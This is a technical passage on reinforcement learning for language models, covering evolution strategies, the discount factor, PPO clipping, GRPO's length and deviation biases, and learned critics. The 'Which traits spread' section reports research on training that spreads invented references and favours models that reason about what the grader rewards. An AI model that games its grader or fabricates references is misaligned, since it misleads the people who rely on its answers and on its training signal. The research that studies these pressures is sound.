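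A year earlier, Tim Salimans and colleagues had used ES to train deep networks for games and control, with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Salimans's team used 10,000 perturbations per update and needed more experience than reinforcement learning did. ES is easy to run on many machines, because each one can recreate a perturbation from its random seed and only has to report a return.

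Exploring parameters seemed unsuited to very large networks, such as language models with billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which the difficulty of doing this grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the difficulty of exploring actions grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode length.

### Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

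Qiu and colleagues nevertheless used ES to adjust all the parameters of language models, with only 30 perturbations per update. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question instead of training a critic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models, with the better of two GRPO settings:

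| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods evaluated the same number of training samples. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for every model but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each. In most cases, ES matched the other methods' accuracy with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

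A second test rewarded models for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce a few meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with ES did not do this, even without such a penalty.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a smaller advantage with a newer model of 4 billion parameters:

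| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

They also trained the model on the four tasks in turn. With 100 updates per task, ES moved the parameters about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction nearly perpendicular to GRPO's. Almost all of the ES movement was random drift. Purely random updates would move a model with d parameters about α√(dT/N) after T updates. For α = 0.00075 and N = 30, that is 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

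This drift may have side effects. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points but GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 updates per task, ES also erased much of what the model had learned on earlier tasks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that the distance moved predicts forgetting in general.

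ES saves memory because it does not backpropagate through the model, but *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) says that it often requires many GPU-hours. These tasks also suit ES because each answer receives a single score. In a task with rewards at many steps, ES would add them into one total and lose track of which action earned which reward.

### The missing discount factor

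Most implementations of policy gradient methods omit the factor γᵗ from the update at step t, although they still discount the rewards within Q. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.0066 at step 500, so an agent that kept it would learn very little from the later parts of an episode.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, DDPG and SAC. All eight omitted the discount factor from the state distribution, and only one of the original papers pointed this out.

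They proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example resembles the two-state problem, except that the only reward is 1, given for choosing "go" in A and then in B. Let the probabilities of "go" be p₁ in A and p₂ in B. Without the factor γᵗ, the update to p₁ is γp₂ and the update to p₂ is p₁.

If these were the slopes of some function, the total climb between two points would not depend on the route. But raising p₁ from 0 to 1 and then p₂ from 0 to 1 gives a climb of 0 + 1 = 1, while raising p₂ first gives 0 + γ = γ. The two totals are equal only if γ = 1. Nota and Thomas's proof uses the corresponding rule for derivatives: if the slopes formed the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to p₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to p₁. Here the former is γ and the latter is 1.

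An update can be useful without being a gradient, as temporal-difference learning is, so Nota and Thomas also looked for a case in which it fails badly. Their agent chooses "left" with the same probability p in every state, and γ is 0:

| State | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −1 |
| Second | −2, then +100 later | +2, then −100 later |

Always going left gives the highest first reward and the highest total. With γ = 0, however, the update counts only the reward that immediately follows each action. That reward is 2 higher for left in the first state and 4 higher for right in the second, so p falls until the agent always goes right. Its first reward is then −1 and its total is −99, both the worst possible. If the update kept the factor γᵗ, the second state would have no weight and the agent would learn to go left.

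A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that long episodes allow similar examples with γ = 0.99 or higher. Their results concern the exact update summed over an episode, without replay, entropy bonuses or natural gradients, so they do not apply directly to all eight algorithms. Nota and Thomas do not explain why methods without the factor work well in practice. When γ is 1, the update is the exact gradient of the undiscounted return, which researchers often want to maximise.

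### PPO's clipped objective

PPO departs from the theorem in another way, because it makes several updates with the same data. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let Â be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â],

where the clip function replaces values of ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. A common choice is ε = 0.2.

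Before the first update on a batch, every ρ is 1 and nothing is clipped. The derivative of ρÂ is then Â∇ln π, so PPO's gradient is an ordinary policy gradient estimate, apart from the missing γᵗ and any errors in the advantages. After that update, the states and advantages still come from the old policy.

Clipping removes an action's contribution to the gradient once its probability ratio ρ rises above 1 + ε if the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if the advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula keeps that contribution when the probability has moved the wrong way, so PPO can still correct the change.

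Suppose that the data in the two-state problem come from p = 0.5 and that the advantages are exact. With the states weighted by visits per episode, the slopes are:

| Current p | Slope of J | Slope of PPO's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 4.2 | 0 |

The two slopes agree at p = 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.6, PPO's objective does not count the additional visits to B. Above 0.6, clipping makes the objective's slope zero even though the return would keep rising, and the agent must collect new data before it can improve further.

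### How closely updates match the gradient

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO and TRPO's gradient estimates from about 2,000 steps, the usual number, with a "true" gradient estimated from as many as ten million. The tests were on simulated walking robots. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

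The estimates agreed poorly with the true gradient, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training, yet the agents kept improving. Because the true gradient was itself approximated by averaging the same kind of estimate, the comparison measured noise and would not have detected a bias from the critic or the missing discount factor.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared PPO's objective with the actual return. Early in training the two rose together, but later, steps that increased the objective often reduced the return. Using several orders of magnitude more data did not fix this for PPO, but it made TRPO's objective match the return much better.

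Small improvements in the gradient may matter a lot. The learned value baseline made the estimates only slightly more consistent, but without it the agents' rewards were almost ten times lower. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) similarly found that a better critic gave PPO more consistent gradients and better performance on a hopping robot. But in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023), the settings that performed better on a reaching task had worse gradients.

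Wei and colleagues made a more precise measurement in 2026, using about two million episodes for each reference gradient. They found that the average cosine similarity for a batch of B episodes is close to

c/√(1 + ν/B).

Here c is the similarity between the average estimate and the true gradient, so it reflects bias. The noise scale ν is the variance of single-episode estimates divided by the squared length of their average. For a simulated two-legged runner, the formula's median error was only 0.003.

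They used a version of GRPO whose average estimate points exactly along the gradient, so c = 1. Its noise scale on the runner was about 144, 1,949 and 4,032 for episodes of 5, 25 and 200 steps, which gives the following similarities:

| Steps per episode | 16 episodes | 1,024 episodes | 65,536 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

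PPO's bootstrapping critic lowered c but usually also reduced the noise. This should help PPO most when batches are small and episodes are long, which matched the training results on the runner. GRPO overtook PPO at 16 episodes per batch when episodes had 5 steps, but never did when they had 200 steps.

### Is a roughly correct direction enough?

A defender of these methods can reply that an update only has to point roughly along the gradient. Sutton and colleagues themselves noted that a small update improves performance if its inner product with the gradient is positive.

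Wei and colleagues give a bound that shows what a poor direction costs. If β limits how sharply J curves, a step of length η whose direction has cosine similarity c with the gradient raises J by at least

ηc|∇J| − βη²/2.

With the best choice of η, this guaranteed gain is proportional to c², so a similarity of 0.06 guarantees only about 0.4% of the gain from the exact gradient. Noisy estimates can still train a good policy over many small steps, because their errors tend to cancel. This plausibly explains the steady improvement that Ilyas and colleagues observed.

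Bias does not cancel in this way. In Nota and Thomas's failure case, the update always points directly away from the gradient, however small the steps are. A small bias can also matter near a good policy, where the true gradient is close to zero.

Greater similarity to the ordinary gradient is not always better. The natural gradient is designed to point in a different direction, and following it can lead to a good policy much faster. Its inner product with the ordinary gradient is positive unless the gradient is zero.

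ES can work even when its updates agree only weakly with the gradient. If the return is approximately linear over the size of the perturbations, the similarity between an ES update and the gradient is about √(N/d), where N is the number of perturbations and d the number of parameters. With 30 perturbations and 4 billion parameters, that is less than 0.0001, so the bound guarantees almost no progress. But the bound allows for J curving equally sharply in every direction. Hoy and colleagues found evidence that most directions hardly affect performance on the trained task, so the random part of each ES update does it little harm.

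## Why language models are trained with policy gradients

In robotics and games, most methods that follow a policy gradient also learn a value function, called a critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how developers train language models from reward and found that, by contrast, policy gradient methods without a critic have become the default. Text generation suits these methods in several ways, but some methods with new critics introduced in 2026 have outperformed them in small-scale tests.

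### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Yang and colleagues describe this as an MDP:

| Part of the MDP | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | the next token, from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 |
| Transition | the chosen token joins the text, with certainty |
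| Reward | usually 0 until the answer ends, then a single score |
| Discount factor | usually 1 |
| Policy | the language model |
| Episode | one complete answer |

The score may come from checking the result of a calculation, running tests on a program, or using a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Because the transitions are certain, the model reaches a particular partial text with a probability equal to the product of its own token probabilities. The state visitation therefore contains nothing unknown, so there is less need for a theorem that avoids its derivative. The whole-episode formula is enough. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward R, it reads

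∇J = E[R ∇ln π(y|x)],

where ln π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. The formula still holds if the model also receives outside text, such as error messages from a compiler, because the probabilities of that text do not depend on θ. The policy gradient theorem becomes useful when the learner wants to give each token its own action value.

### Why training the policy is convenient

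Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text, so the model already gives a probability for every action in every state. A policy gradient method can start adjusting these probabilities immediately. Q-learning needs estimates of future reward, which pretraining does not provide. Pretraining also helps the policy avoid long plateaus during training.

A language model can answer any prompt repeatedly during training, whereas someone has to put a robot back in its starting position before each new attempt. The average reward of several answers directly estimates the prompt's value. Yang and colleagues describe this extra sampling as a substitute for a learned critic.

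The critic in PPO also typically doubles the memory required, because it is another full-sized language model. ReMax, an early alternative, generates a single answer by choosing the model's most likely token at each step, and uses that answer's reward as the baseline. According to the survey, it matched PPO's performance with half the GPU memory and twice the training speed.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

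The leave-one-out method samples K answers to a prompt and gives each answer a baseline equal to the average reward of the others:

bᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ Rⱼ, summed over all j except i.

The model samples the answers independently, so this baseline does not depend on the answer it applies to, and the gradient stays correct on average. REINFORCE with this baseline is called RLOO.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

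Advᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation).

Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43:

| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 1 | −0.33 |
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which a proper baseline should exclude. But *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that the answer's reward minus the group mean is always (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out advantage. This factor is 0.75 for K = 4, as in the table, and has the same effect as a slightly smaller step size.

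If all four rewards are 0, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no gradient. The same happens if all four answers are correct. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets all four answers wrong in 66% of groups, and all 16 wrong in 19% of groups of 16. At a success rate of 1%, these figures are 96% and 85%. Generating answers takes most of the computing time, and for these groups that time is wasted. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples other prompts instead. An accurate critic would let the learner use them. It would assign a value of 0.1 to the prompt with the 10% success rate, so each wrong answer would have an advantage of −0.1.

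### The effects of dividing by length and by deviation

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, write out GRPO's full objective. It applies PPO's clipping to every token, averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Before any clipping, and apart from the penalty, its gradient is

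(1/K) Σ (Advᵢ/Tᵢ) ∇ln π(yᵢ|x), summed over the answers,

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i. The true policy gradient contains neither the division by Tᵢ nor the division by the standard deviation.

Dividing by length gives equally wrong answers different weights. In the group of four, a wrong answer of 100 tokens has a weight of −0.58/100 = −0.0058, and one of 1,000 tokens has a weight of −0.00058. A model that cannot solve a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by writing more. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. Using the same divisor for every answer would avoid both effects.

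The division by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the question contributes

∇p/√(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Training then maximises the average of this quantity instead of the average success rate. Questions that the model almost always or almost never solves receive the most weight. In small groups the effect is weaker, because the rewards for such questions are usually all the same and contribute nothing. The expected weights on ∇p are:

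| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

Extra weight on hard questions may be welcome, but questions that the model has nearly mastered receive just as much.

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used a simpler algorithm without either division. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model over hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. Training was most stable when they used each batch for a single update with a plain policy gradient, corrected for small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.

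Reusing a batch is harder because the correct importance weight for an answer is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. Zheng and colleagues showed that weighting each token separately is a first-order approximation, which replaces the product of the ratios 1 + δₜ with 1 + Σδₜ. If every ratio in a 1,000-token answer is 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If every ratio is 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. The approximation therefore fails after small changes to the policy. In their experiments, several updates per batch required clipping and a way to keep the model's internal routing fixed.

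### Which traits spread

GRPO reinforces everything in an answer that beats its group average, including features that did nothing to earn the reward. Suppose that each possible answer has its own softmax score and the model takes a small natural gradient step of size α. The probability of each answer y then changes by απ(y)Adv(y). Let z(y) measure some trait of the answer, for instance whether it contains an invented reference. The average of z changes by

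α Σ π(y) Adv(y) z(y) = α Cov(z, Adv),

because the advantages average to zero. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with high advantages, whatever the reason.

In the group of four, suppose the correct answer and one of the wrong ones contain an invented reference. The covariance between the presence of an invented reference and the reward minus the group mean is (0.75 − 0.25)/4 = 0.125, so the update makes invented references more likely. Such associations average out over many groups if they are due to chance, but not if they persist.

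*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula of this type and identifies it as the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In language models trained with GRPO, the formula's estimates closely followed the measured changes in traits that the reward did not target.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of answers and has an average advantage of Ā, each batch raises its log-weight in proportion to πĀ. This has the same form as the gradient for a softmax score, so rare behaviours also start slowly. A behaviour that has an average advantage of 0.1 and occurs in half of all answers initially gains more than five times as much log-weight as one that has an average advantage of 0.9 and occurs in 1% of answers. For Beam, frequency and advantage together predicted the changes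 during training more accurately than frequency alone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring these pressures, to find out which of them make undesirable traits more common. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when training favours a model that reasons about how to obtain reward, and suggests that this is more likely when tasks are more diverse. If there are ten tasks, for example, working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them, while a trick that works in only one helps only when that task comes up.

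### Action values from token probabilities

Yang and colleagues found few attempts to train language models with value-based methods, off-policy actor-critic methods or bootstrapped targets, and none that follow the slope of a learned Q function, as soft actor-critic does. They explain that passing gradients through a large critic takes too much compute and that existing versions for discrete actions assume far fewer actions than there are tokens in a vocabulary.

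The value-based attempts mostly build on the relation between policies and values in soft Q-learning, with a reference policy added. Suppose that the model maximises its expected reward minus τ KL(π, π_ref), where π_ref is the model before training. The best policy then satisfies

Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

for every token a. The change in a token's log-probability therefore measures its advantage, and a language model can represent action values without any new outputs. When the only reward comes at the end, Q(s, a) is simply the value of the text with the token a added. Adding up the equations for all the tokens of an answer cancels the values of the partial texts and leaves

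R = V(x) + τ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

A prompt might have two possible answers, one wrong and one right, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the best policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.45, and V(x) is 0.247. The formula then gives 0.247 + 0.5 ln(0.45/0.1), which is 1, for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. As in Path Consistency Learning, the learner can use this relation to train on answers from any source.

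Yang and colleagues describe three methods that train the language model itself on value-learning objectives. Q-SFT turns Q-learning into a modified form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the token probabilities encode the action values. TBRM minimises one temporal-difference error for the whole answer instead of one per token. ShiQ uses targets that cover several tokens, and has a proof of convergence. A fourth method, Q♯, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate network to estimate Q∗. Q♯ adds these estimates to the language model's token scores during generation, which makes tokens with higher values more likely.

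The survey credits these methods with several advantages over policy gradients: better sample efficiency for ShiQ and TBRM, more stable training for Q-SFT and Q♯, and convergence guarantees for ShiQ and Q♯. But it says that systematic comparisons across tasks and model sizes are missing. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) cite evaluations on language tasks in which earlier methods that let a critic drive the policy often did worse than supervised training.

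### What a critic could add

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem, then makes a mistake that lowers its chance to 10%. It notices the mistake, which raises its chance to 90%, and finally gives the correct answer. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 from the reward of 1 gives every token an advantage of 0.75, including the tokens that made the mistake. An accurate critic would divide the same 0.75 into −0.15 for the mistake, +0.8 for the correction and +0.1 for the final step.

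Since the transitions are certain, the exact advantage of a token is the change in V when the token joins the text. In practice V contains errors, so PPO mixes these changes with the final reward. Let δₜ be the change in the critic's estimate at token t, with the reward taking the place of the next estimate at the last token. The advantage of token t is then

δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the advantage estimate depends entirely on the critic's estimates of two successive texts. At λ = 1, it reduces to R − V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

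Values of λ common in other applications are unsuitable for long answers. With λ = 0.95, the final reward of a 1,000-token answer has a weight of less than 10⁻²² at the first token. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that made critic-free training popular, compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. In one of their own tests, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, lowering λ from 1 to about 0.9999 significantly improved the results. The poor reputation of critics may therefore be partly due to unsuitable settings.

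### Critics with extra information

A critic is used only during training, so its input can include information that the policy will not have later. Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral call such a critic a privileged value function. The extra information can include a reference solution, or other answers to the same prompt along with their rewards. The gradient stays correct on average if this information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. The critic's input must therefore exclude the rest of the answer it is evaluating and that answer's reward.

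The experiments trained a model with 4 billion parameters on Sudoku, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on the Reasoning Gym collection of puzzles. In every comparison, the privileged critic led to higher rewards than both an ordinary critic and the group mean. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where the privileged critic was given the completed grid. Without it, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution. The ordinary critic did worse than the group mean in Sudoku and slightly worse on the program task, but better on Reasoning Gym.

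Their second method, TETHER, does not need privileged information beyond the rewards of the other answers. It uses the baseline

(1 − ρ)bᵢ + ρV(sₜ),

where bᵢ is the leave-one-out average. Training starts with ρ = 0, and after each batch the method adjusts ρ towards the value that would have predicted the rewards best. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. Against the group mean, it did better on Reasoning Gym and on formal mathematical proofs, about equally well on the program task, and worse in Sudoku.

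The critics needed two extra machines with eight GPUs each, which raised the total from two to four machines for Reasoning Gym and from four to six for Sudoku. Venkatraman and colleagues gave every method the same number of sampled answers. The group-mean method could have sampled more with the extra machines, so these results do not show that a critic is the better use of hardware.

Manvi and colleagues gave their critic up to 32 answers to the same problem, each with its reward. The critic can compare an unfinished answer with these examples to identify which lines of reasoning tend to succeed. The researchers checked its estimates by continuing partial answers several times and measuring how often the continuations succeeded. In the middle third of answers, where an ordinary critic was least accurate, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

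They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 new answers. Both critics learned beforehand from a large set of recorded answers and stayed fixed. The percentages of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems were:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 72.35 | 45.55 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 | 58.05 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 | 55.08 |
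| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 | 47.81 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 | 57.42 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 | 70.31 |

The in-context critic helped most when its estimates alone determined each token's advantage. With the ordinary critic, the same setting removed nearly all the benefit of training. Both critics learned from the same recorded answers, so the additional data alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison with GRPO is less fair, because GRPO did not use the recorded answers. The test also covered only one small model and one short round of training, during which the critic did not have to adapt to a changing policy.

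### A critic inside the model

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) introduced POISE, a method that doesn't need a second model. It uses a linear regression to predict the average reward for a prompt from signals that the language model already computes as it reads the prompt and writes an answer. In tests on recorded answers, the regression was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the language model.

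A baseline that depends on an answer's own signals would bias the gradient. POISE therefore samples two answers per prompt and uses the signals from each to predict the baseline for the other. When Choi and colleagues used each answer's own signals instead, the average score on seven mathematics tests fell from 50.1 to 40.7. PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3, so the advantage of POISE over PPO is mostly that it needs less compute.

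Sampling only two answers per prompt also leaves room for more prompts in each batch. If a batch contains N answers, with m answers per prompt, the variance of its gradient is

(W + mB)/N,

where W is the variance between answers to the same prompt and B is the variance between prompts. If W and B are equal, eight answers per prompt give 4.5 times the variance of one answer per prompt. GRPO needs large groups for an accurate baseline and therefore has to accept fewer prompts.

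Choi and colleagues trained two models on tasks from six areas, including mathematics, programming and science, with the same computing budget for each method. The average scores on 17 benchmarks were:

| Model | RLOO, 2 answers | DAPO, 8 answers | POISE, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 56.42 | 56.75 | 58.10 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 48.32 | 47.96 | 49.92 |

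RLOO did about as well as DAPO, even though RLOO's baseline was the reward of only one other answer. This supports the argument for using more prompts. POISE added another 1.6 to 1.7 points by predicting a better baseline, but it still gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

### Can critics be made reliable?

Zheng and colleagues left critics out of their analysis because they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable value models in a general and scalable way. The results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with "impossible", at least for small models. They are weaker evidence about scale, because the models trained with the new critics had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, compared with 30 billion in the Qwen experiments. The new critics also rely on reference solutions, groups of graded answers or the model's internal signals, and reference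 solutions are not available for every task.

Asadulaev and colleagues defend training without a critic on different grounds. They argue that the signals passed backwards through the model to compute the gradient already carry information about how earlier text affects later reward. Their proof replaces tokens with continuous quantities, so the result is only approximate for real tokens. Even if they are right, when a response makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO still gives the mistake the same positive advantage as the correction.

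Critics may become more attractive as tasks get longer. Training has to wait for the slowest answer in each sampled group, which is a short wait when answers take seconds, but an agent may work on a single task for hours. Yang and colleagues report that critics already help with long chains of reasoning, where a single score at the end gives little information about individual steps. Venkatraman and colleagues expect larger benefits for agents with long tasks, although they did not test any. In all of these experiments with critics, the learned values guide a policy gradient, and the model never chooses tokens by acting greedily on them.
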